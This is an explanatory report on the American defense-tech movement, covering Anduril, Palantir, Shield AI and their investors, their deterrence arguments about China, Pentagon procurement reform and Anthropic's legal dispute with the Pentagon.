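# The defense-tech movement for a new "arsenal of democracy"

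## Who the companies and investors are and how they grew

The defense-tech movement is a loose group of American technology companies and venture investors who want the United States to build AI-enabled weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers to deter China from starting a war. They also want the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) to change how it buys weapons. The movement dates from about 2017 and has grown much faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its best-known companies are Anduril, Palantir, Shield AI and Scale AI, and its best-known investors are Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

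The slogan comes from a radio address on December 29, 1940, in which Franklin Roosevelt told Americans that they "must be the great arsenal of democracy". The United States would not enter the Second World War for another year. Roosevelt wanted American factories to arm Britain and the other countries fighting the Axis, and he hoped that Americans would not have to join the fighting. By 1945 American industry had built nearly 300,000 military aircraft. Anduril used the phrase in the title of its 2022 manifesto, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", and has since named two factory projects Arsenal-1 and Arsenal-2.

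The movement wants to displace, or at least join, the prime contractors, or primes. These are companies such as Lockheed Martin and RTX that hold major weapons contracts directly with the government and pass parts of the work to smaller suppliers. Primes develop many of their new weapons with government money, while defense-tech companies rely more on venture funds. These funds pool money from pension funds, university endowments and rich individuals to buy stakes in young private companies, expecting to lose money on most of them and make it all back on a few. If a fund pays $1 billion for a thirtieth of a company, the company's "valuation" is $30 billion. The valuation reflects what investors think the company's future is worth, and the government may have bought very little from it so far.

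### Origins

Palantir is the oldest of the group. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded it in 2003 to sell data-analysis software to intelligence agencies, and the CIA's venture arm, In-Q-Tel, was an early backer. Few investors followed, and as late as 2018 venture capitalists invested in defense "rarely, if at all", according to Fortune (2026).

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch, and Google took a contract to help. Thousands of Google employees objected and asked the company to promise never to build "warfare technology". In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. The protest got Google out of the project but did not stop it. Palantir took over the work, which grew into the Maven Smart System, its military software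 for combining intelligence, finding targets and planning strikes. The system is now one of the most important software programs in the American military. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Trae Stephens and Palmer Luckey founded Anduril in 2017 with Brian Schimpf, Joseph Chen and Matt Grimm. According to Arena's interview *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, Stephens and Luckey had talked for several years about a company that would develop weapons in-house and sell them off the shelf, modeled on Stark Industries from the Iron Man comics. Luckey had made a fortune by selling Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, to Facebook. Stephens had worked in intelligence, then as an early employee of Palantir, then as a partner at Founders Fund, the venture firm that Thiel co-founded. He is still a partner there and is also Anduril's executive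 chairman. The movement's core is a small circle of people who started Palantir, ran Founders Fund and set up Anduril.

### The companies

Anduril, the flagship company, makes drones, low-cost cruise missiles, rocket motors, radars and uncrewed submarines. It connects them through Lattice, software that combines data from thousands of sensors into one live map and directs drones and weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026) put the cost of the Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio at $900 million and its production space at more than 5 million square feet. That space is still planned; Stephens told Arena that the plant would grow from 800,000 square feet to 5 million over five or six years.

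Arsenal-2, in Maryland, is an unusual project for a drone company because it will make parts for crewed submarines, the Navy's nuclear-powered Virginia class. Anduril will deliver the parts to the two established shipyards for final assembly, to help them build the submarines faster. Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new 'software-defined' shipyard*, reported a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion and $3.7 billion of Anduril's own money, with first operations in 2030.

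Palantir sells software, not weapons. It is the only one of the four companies that is publicly traded, so its accounts are public. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported that American businesses brought in $984 million in the third quarter of 2026, exceeding the $953 million from US government customers for the first time. Palantir's executives have also made much of the movement's argument. Karp, its chief executive, co-wrote "The Technological Republic", and Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, wrote "The Defense Reformation".

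Shield AI, founded in 2015, sells Hivemind, software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, and the V-BAT surveillance drone. In February 2026 the Air Force chose it to supply autonomy software for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a program of uncrewed jets that will accompany fighter planes, as Singsit (2026) reported in *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*. Anduril builds one of the program's aircraft. Shield AI is also developing its own jet, the X-BAT, which takes off vertically. In early November its chief executive, Gary Steele, promised a first flight before the end of 2026.

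Scale AI is unusual among these companies. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016 to label the data that other companies use to train AI models, and it has since sold data work and AI planning tools to the Pentagon. Its part in the movement owes at least as much to Wang's advocacy as to its products. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". Five months later Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to run Meta's AI effort.

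### The investors

Founders Fund has backed Anduril since the beginning. In June 2025 it put $1 billion into a single Anduril round. *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation, Anduril is nearing the size of the big defense firms* (Mathews, 2025) reports that, according to the fund, this was the largest check it had ever written. By then, a partner in the fund was chairing Anduril, an arrangement that is common in venture capital but would be very unusual at a prime contractor.

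a16z came to defense later and more noisily. In January 2022 Katherine Boyle, a partner there, published "Building American Dynamism", an essay arguing that technologists could end national stagnation by building companies that serve the national interest, in defense but also in housing, education and manufacturing. The phrase became the name of an investment practice. a16z gave it $600 million in April 2024 and nearly $1.2 billion in January 2026, out of $15 billion that the firm raised in that second round. It also invests in defense from its other funds. a16z is among Shield AI's backers, and it led Anduril's $5 billion round of May 2026 together with another firm, Thrive Capital.

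### Growth since 2022

Most of the figures below come from the companies or from data firms that track private investment. Anduril's latest results are from Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round*, Shield AI's financing is from Stanciuc's *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* (2026), and the data firm Crunchbase's yearly funding totals are from Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026).

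| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril's valuation | $14 billion (2024); $30.5 billion (June 2025) | $61 billion (May 2026) | Mathews; Washington Technology |
| Anduril's yearly revenue | $1 billion (2024) | $2.2 billion (2025) | Mathews; Washington Technology |
| Palantir's quarterly revenue from the US government | $486 million (third quarter of 2025) | $953 million (third quarter of 2026) | Gerut |
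| Palantir's Army agreement | none | up to $10 billion over ten years (August 2025) | US Army |
| Shield AI's valuation | $12.7 billion (mid-2026) | $28.8 billion (November 2026, conditional) | Fortune; Stanciuc |
| Venture money for defense tech | $1.6 billion (2020); $9.6 billion (2025) | $14.6 billion (January to May 2026) | Tech Times |

Shield AI's valuation is the least certain. The company is raising $2.5 billion ($2 billion in equity and $500 million in debt) to help buy Echodyne, which makes compact radars that detect drones. The financing goes ahead only if the purchase closes, which Shield AI expects in early 2027. Some of the increase in valuation may also simply reflect the addition of Echodyne, which costs up to $5.3 billion.

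Estimates of venture investment in defense tech vary widely between data firms. For 2025, Crunchbase counts $9.6 billion, while Defense News (2026) reports $17.9 billion from CB Insights and $49.1 billion from PitchBook. The latter two include "dual-use" companies, whose products have civilian as well as military buyers, and PitchBook includes even those that sell mainly to civilians. All three show a steep rise in 2025, of between 80% and 220%. Crunchbase's yearly total stayed between $2.8 billion and $3.8 billion from 2022 through 2024, so the rise came later than the usual story about Ukraine suggests. The Washington Times (2026) credits the acceleration to the second Trump administration, which has publicly asked for more venture capital. The money is also concentrated, with Anduril's May round alone making up about a third of the 2026 figure.

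Contract announcements are easy to misread because they usually give a ceiling, the most that the government may order over the life of a contract. The government owes money only when it obligates it, meaning that it legally commits a sum to a particular order. Palantir's agreement with the Army has a $10 billion ceiling and combined 75 existing contracts into one. Anduril's agreement with the Army, signed in March 2026 and worth up to $20 billion over ten years, also consolidates its existing contracts. If the Army spent the full amount evenly, it would pay Anduril $2 billion a year, a little less than the company's entire revenue in 2025.

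A contract's ceiling can be far higher than the amount the government orders. In early 2025 Anduril took over Microsoft's project to build augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, which Mathews described as worth up to $22 billion. That September the Army gave Anduril $159 million to develop a prototype of the successor. Shield AI (2026) announced that the Navy had added $150 million to its existing agreement with the company in October 2026. That figure is much smaller than $22 billion but firmer, because it is the value of a modification the Navy has signed.

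All of these companies are still small compared with the primes. Lockheed Martin sold about $75 billion of goods and services in 2025 and Northrop Grumman about $42 billion, so Anduril's revenue was around 3% of Lockheed's. But when investors priced Anduril at $30.5 billion in June 2025, Mathews noted that it was approaching half the value of Northrop, which at that point had roughly forty times Anduril's revenue. At the latest valuation of $61 billion, investors are paying about 28 times Anduril's 2025 sales because they're betting that it will become a prime, or the equivalent of several.

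By a crude estimate, the two largest companies, Anduril and Palantir, receive about 1.4% of the Pentagon's contract spending. Anduril's 2025 revenue plus four quarters of Palantir's US government revenue at the latest rate comes to about $6 billion, while the Pentagon obligated roughly $445 billion on contracts in fiscal 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office. This overstates their share because it includes Anduril's foreign sales and Palantir's work for civilian agencies. Adding Shield AI and the smaller startups would raise the share a little, and adding SpaceX, which also grew up on venture money and launches many of the Pentagon's satellites, would raise it considerably more. The primes and their suppliers would still get most of the money.

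### Sales to allies and the European search for alternatives

The companies also sell to American allies. Anduril has delivered large uncrewed submarines to the Royal Australian Navy and builds them in Australia, and NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025. The newest big customer is Poland, whose defense ministry signed a contract on November 27, 2026 for five years' access to Maven for about $300 million, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026). The Polish forces will call the system Saturn, and talks on the deal began in 2023, according to *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (Jones, 2026). The sum is modest for Palantir, less than a third of what the US government pays it in one quarter. The deal matters more because it shows a large NATO member on Russia's border choosing Palantir's software while France, Germany and the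 Netherlands are trying to avoid doing so.

They worry about dependence, because a military that plans its operations on one foreign company's software relies on that company, and on the government that regulates it, to keep the software running in a crisis. European officials see the same problem in satellite communications, where Elon Musk's SpaceX dominates. In July 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a declaration to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defense, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. Its starting point is Arcadia, a French military AI platform.

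Progress since then has been uneven. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says France plans to have Arcadia ready for field use by mid-2027, with several suppliers. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years. Germany has drawn up a shortlist without Palantir. A person familiar with the German plans told Reuters that the candidates could not match Palantir, but should meet about 80% of Germany's needs within a year and would keep the data under national control. The source did not specify which needs would go unmet.

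NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had found no other product that could combine such varied data as flexibly as Palantir's. Some European officials concede that Europe has nothing with Palantir's scale or operational experience. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister for arms procurement, thinks Europe has the knowledge but that it is "very fragmented". The best-funded European contender is the German company Helsing, which raised $1.8 billion at an $18 billion valuation in July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation*). Helsing unveiled its own military intelligence software, Clarity, only in November, a little over two weeks before Poland signed for Maven.

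## Why the movement says America needs AI weapons

The war the movement most wants to prevent is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Its members argue that China might win that war today, and that American forces would use up their best missiles within days and wait years for replacements. They say cheap weapons that largely steer themselves could fill the gap sooner than anything else the Pentagon could buy, and that Chinese leaders would not order an invasion once they saw it would fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial.

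Stephens (2022) emphasized technology in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, writing that "China wins" in the Pentagon's wargames of a conflict with China and that "only superior military technology can credibly deter war". In August 2024, Anduril shifted the emphasis to production. It announced the Arsenal-1 factory with a paper called "Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy", which TWZ's *"Hyperscale" Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril* describes. Anduril argued that the side that can replace its losses wins a long war, so American industry must make "orders of magnitude more" weapons. It calls the goal "affordable mass", meaning weapons simple and cheap enough to build in the tens of thousands.

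History better supports the 2024 version. In the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Eyck Freymann and Harry Halem could find no good example, apart from the late Cold War, of a country deterring a great-power rival that had stronger industry "simply by displaying a technological advantage".

### Does China win the wargames?

Stephens gave no source for his claim. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, had made it two years earlier in his book *The Kill Chain*. Brose wrote that in wargames against China over the previous decade, "we have lost almost every single time" (quoted in Hammes's 2021 review of the book). He had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee and was in a good position to know. Pete Hegseth, now the defense secretary, said in November 2024 that "we lose every time", according to The EurAsian Times. But the games are classified,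 so outsiders rely on what officials choose to tell them.

The most detailed account, which Air Force general Clint Hinote gave Defense News in 2021, is more mixed. The Air Force lost its 2018 war game in record time and lost again in 2019. In 2020 it stopped an invasion of Taiwan, with heavy losses, with the help of a mass of small, cheap drones over the Taiwan Strait, larger drones flying beside fighters, and cargo planes dropping pallets of missiles. After seeing the American force, the officer playing China at first declined to invade because it was "not rational". He went ahead because the Air Force wanted to play the game out.

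His hesitation is probably the best piece of evidence for the movement, since it is a small example of deterrence by denial. But the winning force also had a new crewed fighter, fortified airfields across the Pacific and a command network that did not exist. The Air Force was about to ask Congress to pay for this kind of force, and it had invited congressional staff to help shape the game.

Unclassified games have often gone better for the United States. *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes an invasion game run 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios, but the US Navy lost two aircraft carriers in most games, and the United States lost an average of 283 aircraft in the base scenario. China won outright when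 Taiwan fought alone.

Cancian and colleagues offer what they call informed guesses about why the classified games come out worse. Many cover only the first few days of a war, before American reinforcements arrive. Designers make some games hard on purpose, to find weak points or shake officers out of complacency. They may also overestimate China's skill. Before the Gulf War of 1991, models based on the Iraqi army's apparent strength predicted American casualties several orders of magnitude too high.

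"China wins" therefore fairly describes the results of some Pentagon games, but it is a poor forecast of the war. Freymann and Halem (2025) think that the US military could defeat China's today, but on "increasingly thin margins". The margins may have become thinner since. CSIS expected that in 2026 the United States would have about 3,650 JASSM-ERs, which are long-range cruise missiles launched from aircraft. Its base case assumed that these missiles could hit ships, which was uncertain. JINSA (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, estimates that the United States had roughly 1,500 left after the 2026 war with Iran. In an unclassified game that the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, reported in April 2026, the Air Force that current plans would produce by 2035 failed to repel an invasion (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*).

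### How long would the missiles last?

In March 2026, while launching his book "Mobilize", Sankar said that the United States needs 800 days of weapons to deter China and has 8 (TBPN Digest, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar launches 'Mobilize'*, 2026). Anduril's 2024 paper had predicted that a war with China would exhaust American weapons in less than a week, and put the average time to replenish key weapons at two years.

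The eight-day figure almost certainly comes from CSIS's wargames. CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* warned that the United States would probably run out of "some munitions", such as long-range precision missiles, in less than a week. According to the Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Run Out of Anti-Ship Missiles in a Fight With China*, the LRASM, an anti-ship missile of which CSIS expected the United States to have only about 450, ran out within a week in every game, and the more plentiful JASSM lasted until day nine on average. In *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, Jenkins introduced an interview with Sankar with the narrower claim that anti-ship missiles would run out "on day eight". Sankar turned a finding about a few missiles into a claim about American weapons in general, and left out that the United States usually won the games in which those missiles ran out.

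The 800 is harder to trace. For comparison, JINSA proposes that the United States stock, at a minimum, 3.5 times the critical munitions it used in 39 days against Iran. That would be about 137 days of fighting at the same rate. A war with China would use missiles faster, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but 800 is nearly six times as many days. JINSA's estimates do support the broader worry:

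| Missile | Main use | Held, July 2026 | Needed | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 | Shooting down missiles and aircraft | 1,100 | 4,200 | 26% |
| THAAD | Shooting down ballistic missiles | 184 | 700 | 26% |
| JASSM-ER | Long-range strikes from aircraft | 1,500 | 3,850 | 39% |
| Tomahawk | Long-range strikes from ships and submarines | 2,250 | 2,975 | 76% |

Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* argues that low stocks matter less to deterrence than one might think from these numbers. The United States used few of its anti-ship missiles and torpedoes in Iran or Ukraine, and stealth aircraft could attack Chinese ships with guided bombs, at some risk. The success of the Iran campaign may also have made Chinese leaders more cautious.

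The case for AI weapons depends on price as well as the missile shortage, because the Pentagon could respond to a shortage alone by ordering more missiles from the prime contractors. Sankar wants America to build Tomahawks and two naval interceptors as fast as General Motors builds Escalades, one every 90 seconds. Factories running nonstop at that rate would make about 350,000 missiles of each type a year. At $3 million apiece, which is about the right order of magnitude for such missiles, a year's output of one type would cost roughly $1 trillion, the amount Sankar says the United States spends on defense in a year. Production near that scale would require much cheaper weapons, which Anduril proposes to make.

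It is less clear whether cheap weapons can do the same job. TWZ points out that most cheap systems available in 2024 were small and short-ranged, while a war in the Pacific calls for more range and payload, which raise the price. Still, people outside the industry have reached a conclusion similar to the movement's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo*, from August 2026, urges Washington to put production of "precise mass" on a wartime footing immediately.

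### A simple model of deterrence

The logic of denial fits into one line. A state attacks if

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success as its own leaders judge it, V is the value of winning and C is the cost of fighting. Suppose that V is 100 and C is 30. If p is 0.5, attacking brings an expected gain of 50 − 30 = 20, so the leaders attack. If new American weapons cut p to 0.25, attacking brings 25 − 30 = −5, and they don't. The break-even point is p = 0.3, so the weapons need only make success unlikely enough.

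But if the weapons will take three years to arrive and Chinese leaders can see them coming, the build-up gives those leaders a reason to attack before it is finished. Attacking now is worth 20 to them, while waiting is worth nothing because after the cut they would not attack at all. Political scientists call a war started for this reason a preventive war. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains it as a commitment problem, in which the side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

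How much this matters depends on the value of p today. If the movement is right about the wargames and China would win, p is high and a slow, loudly advertised build-up is dangerous, which weakens the movement's own case. If CSIS is closer to the truth and Chinese leaders agree with it, p may already be below 0.3. China would then have no profitable attack to bring forward, and new weapons would mainly stop p from rising as Chinese forces grow. China's restraint so far fits this second case, but it also fits a China that is waiting for better odds. If its leaders expected p to rise from 0.5 to 0.6, they would hold out for a gain of 30 instead of taking 20 now, but news of an American build-up would remove their reason to wait.

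The movement's answer is to move faster. Sankar notes that American factories took 18 months to retool in the Second World War and concludes that the country must start early. Moving faster would shorten the dangerous period but not eliminate it.

China can also build more weapons of its own, which would push p back up, and it already mass-produces drones. Brose has the best reply. According to Hammes, Brose expected even a reformed American military to reach only parity with China, but thought parity would be enough to deter a war in the Pacific. This claim is much more modest than Stephens's insistence on superior technology, and more plausible, since the attacker has to cross a sea.

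Another difficulty is that p is the attacker's estimate, so a weapon doesn't deter Chinese leaders if they don't know about it or don't believe it works. China can count missiles and ships by satellite but can't judge a drone's software that way, and a convincing demonstration may teach China how to defeat the weapon. Freymann and Halem warn that relying on sophisticated technology to offset weak industry raises the risk of miscalculation. Anduril's production argument partly answers this difficulty, because a rival can see a large factory and estimate its output.

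Some deterrence scholars worry more about what happens once a crisis begins. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Brose would judge autonomous weapons by whether they make better decisions than people do under the stress of combat. That may be a reasonable test for a single shot, but it doesn't cover what happens when two sides' machines react to each other faster than either government can follow.

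### "The Technological Republic"

The movement aims its strategic argument at the Pentagon and Congress. Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, wrote "The Technological Republic" (2025) largely for engineers, to persuade them that building weapons is a duty.

The movement's advocates first argue that Silicon Valley owes the country help with its defense because government money paid for much of the research behind the American technology industry. They are right about the history. In the early 1960s, the US military and the space program bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made. The obligation is harder to justify, because a company could also give back to the public by paying taxes or working on medicine or energy.

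The movement also complains that the industry's best engineers turned away from national problems to make consumer apps and social media. Karp and Zamiska see this as partly a failure of nerve. They ask why anyone would court controversy "when you can build another app" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*).

The movement's central claim is that somebody will build AI weapons in any case, so the only question is who. *The Technological Republic* argues that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks an American company can prevent such weapons by refusing to make them, but a weaker one to people who want limits. Even if some country will build AI weapons, it is still undecided how many there will be, how much they will decide for themselves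 and what governments might agree not to do with them. States that had already built nuclear weapons still negotiated limits on them.

Finally, the authors argue that a country needs a shared culture before its people will defend it. They think American schools, national service, religion and a common language once provided one but have since weakened.

Over a weekend in April 2026, Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X, where it had drawn 32 million views by April 22. Palantir called for the United States to consider ending its all-volunteer military so that everyone shares the risk of war. It described Germany's postwar disarmament as an overcorrection and said that Japan's pacifism had outlived its purpose. It also said the atomic age was ending and predicted that AI would be the basis of the next era of deterrence. Hinote, by contrast, credited America's nuclear arsenal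 with keeping the 2020 wargame conventional. The point that drew the most scrutiny was about culture. The book describes some cultures as "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful", and Quiroz-Gutierrez connected this to Palantir's $30 million contract to build software that tracks deportations.

Admirers praised the book's ambition. The columnist George Will compared its sweep to that of Allan Bloom's "The Closing of the American Mind", a bestselling attack on American universities from 1987. Its strongest point is probably that it asks its own side to make sacrifices. Karp and Zamiska tell rich engineers that they have wasted their talents, and they argue for national service on the grounds that elites start wars too easily when other people's children fight them. That argument is hard to reconcile with Palantir's products, because weapons that keep Americans out of danger would weaken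 the restraint they hope to get from a draft.

Hostile reviewers objected that the book promotes its authors' own products. Each step of its argument ends with the government buying more of what Palantir makes. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the premises that the book covers only briefly. Reviewers also complained that the book never defines "the West", although its subtitle promises to discuss the West's future. The missing definition matters when Palantir ranks cultures. If the West means a European heritage, it is odd to want Japan to rearm on its behalf. If it means liberal democracy, the book needs to explain why it discusses cultures instead of governments.

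The 22 points were received more harshly than the book. Carneiro's *The Algorithmic Deterrent* cites reactions from outlets including Engadget, which compared the points to "the ramblings of a comic book villain", and Byline Times, which saw a "technofascist tendency".

### Anthropic and the right to refuse

The claim that someone else will always build it was tested in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two limits on military use. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

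Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

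The Pentagon argues that elected governments make the law on war, and that a supplier should not add its own rules that might disable a system mid-operation. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Hegseth had used two laws against the company, so it sued in two courts, which disagreed.

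On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the charge of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

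The appeals court's ruling allows the Pentagon to bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

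Sankar had an interest in the dispute because Claude had been part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. On October 11 he told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations, and was using models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He also blamed much of the fear of AI on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many followers in AI safety, and called the movement a "doomsday cult". Palantir sells customers the ability to switch between models, so Sankar has a commercial reason to say the change caused no disruption. If he is right, the episode supports the book's claim that one company's refusal will not stop the military from getting AI, and suggests that the Pentagon could have protected its operations by changing suppliers without labeling Anthropic a risk.

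## How the movement wants weapons bought, and who profits

According to Sankar's account of the Claude dispute, the Pentagon dropped one supplier and kept working with its competitors. The movement wants the Pentagon to be able to do the same with weapons, but most major weapons have only one supplier and one customer.

### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

The traditional process for a major weapon has five steps, and reforms since 2025 are changing most of them.

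1. A military service writes a requirement, a detailed statement of what the weapon must do.
2. The service asks for money in a budget that it starts preparing about two years ahead. Congress then provides the money for that particular program, and officials can't easily move it to another.
3. Companies submit proposals, and the Pentagon often picks a winner before anyone has built the weapon.
4. The winner develops the weapon, usually under a cost-plus contract, which repays its allowable costs and adds a fee.
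5. The Pentagon orders production, often at a fixed price. It usually buys from the company that developed the weapon, because nobody else knows how to make it.

The average major weapons program now takes more than 12 years to deliver, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

### The movement's diagnosis

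Stephens blamed the companies' incentives. He wrote that defense firms spend 1% to 4% of revenue on their own research, compared with 10% to 20% at major tech companies, and that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts have a single bidder. The research comparison is somewhat unfair to the primes, since it leaves out the development work the government pays them to do. But their reliance on that funding is also his point, since a company that waits for the government to specify and fund a project has little reason to invent anything.

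Anduril's longer version of the manifesto traces the problem to Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive who became defense secretary in 1961. McNamara brought in a multiyear planning and budgeting system meant to eliminate waste. According to Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document*, predictability seemed worthwhile to him because he did not expect major technological breakthroughs or think that a Soviet surprise threatened the country. Rodriguez (2022) explains in *Defense contracting is broken. Here's how to fix it* that before his reforms, several teams would attack the same problem in different ways. Afterward, the Pentagon cut the duplicates and gave each project one major contract.

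The replacement for America's land-based nuclear missiles is an example of what can follow. In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought a maker of rocket engines and, according to Rodriguez, denied engines to Boeing, its main rival for the contract. Boeing decided not to bid. *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* (Liang, 2025) reports that Northrop's missile, the Sentinel, later overran its 2020 cost estimate by 81%. Anduril has since opened a plant that makes it the third American supplier of solid rocket motors.

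Sankar published "The Defense Reformation" in October 2024 and attached it to his January 2025 statement to the Senate (Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*). It presents 18 theses for the Pentagon, modeled on Martin Luther's 95. His history centers on a 1993 dinner, later called the Last Supper, at which Pentagon leaders warned defense executives that budgets were falling and many of their companies would not survive. Sankar counts 51 prime contractors then and 5 now. Total defense spending fell by roughly a third, not by the 67% he gives, which is about how much the budget for buying weapons fell.

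Sankar thinks the loss of competitors mattered less than the split between defense and the rest of the economy. Chrysler once made missiles as well as cars, and General Mills made artillery as well as cereal. He writes that defense specialists received 6% of defense spending before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86% today. The chart behind these figures covers only major weapon systems. It also has a middle category of aerospace and defense companies, so not all of the other 94% before the Wall fell went to companies like Chrysler and General Mills.

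Sankar blames the Pentagon more than the primes. In Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change*, he said that a monopsonist, a market's only buyer, gets "the industrial base you deserve". The most important of his theses follow from this:

- Parts of the government should compete with each other. Sankar would give the regional commands that fight wars a budget of their own, perhaps 5% of the total, so that the services had to win them as customers.
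- Cost-plus may be right for an aircraft carrier but is wrong "for 95% of things". Companies should pay for their own research and lose the money if it fails.
- Officials should be able to move money between projects within two months instead of two years.
- Program leaders should stay in their jobs. Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear reactors for over thirty years, while officers today rotate every two or three.
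- The Pentagon should obey a 1994 law that tells it to prefer commercial products. Sankar calls this "the most violated law in the land".

Anduril sells mainly to the United States and its allies, so by Sankar's measure it is another defense specialist and would raise the 86% figure. Palantir, which has a large commercial business, is much closer to what he wants.

Another of Sankar's theses has aged badly. He dismissed the fear that companies might turn off their products in wartime as "a tired excuse" for excluding commercial firms, and said contracts could deal with it. Less than two years later, the Pentagon used a similar fear against Anthropic.

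### Cost-plus and the product model

Suppose the Pentagon hires a company to develop a drone under a cost-plus contract, with an estimated cost of $100 million and a fixed fee of $8 million. If the work ends up costing $150 million, the Pentagon pays $158 million. The company's fee stays at $8 million, and US law bans fees that rise automatically with costs, but the company loses nothing by being slow.

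Under the product model, a company spends $60 million of its own money developing a drone, then sells copies for $1 million each. Each copy costs $0.6 million to make, leaving $0.4 million to help recover the development cost. If the company sells *n* drones, its profit in millions of dollars is 0.4*n* − 60.

| Drones bought | The Pentagon pays | Company's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$60 million |
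| 150 | $150 million | $0 |
| 200 | $200 million | $20 million |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $340 million |

The Pentagon pays $200 million for 200 drones. Under a cost-plus contract, it would pay $158 million before buying any and at least $278 million in total for 200, assuming the same manufacturing cost. But much of the saving comes from assuming that a company spending its own money can develop the drone for $60 million instead of $150 million, and the movement has to show that it can.

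The movement's best evidence is SpaceX. Sankar says NASA estimated that developing the company's rocket would cost $4 billion, and that SpaceX did it for $400 million. The saving was real, but NASA paid SpaceX nearly $400 million, in fixed installments as it met milestones, to help develop the rocket and its cargo capsule. SpaceX could also sell launches to satellite companies, whereas a cruise missile has no civilian buyers.

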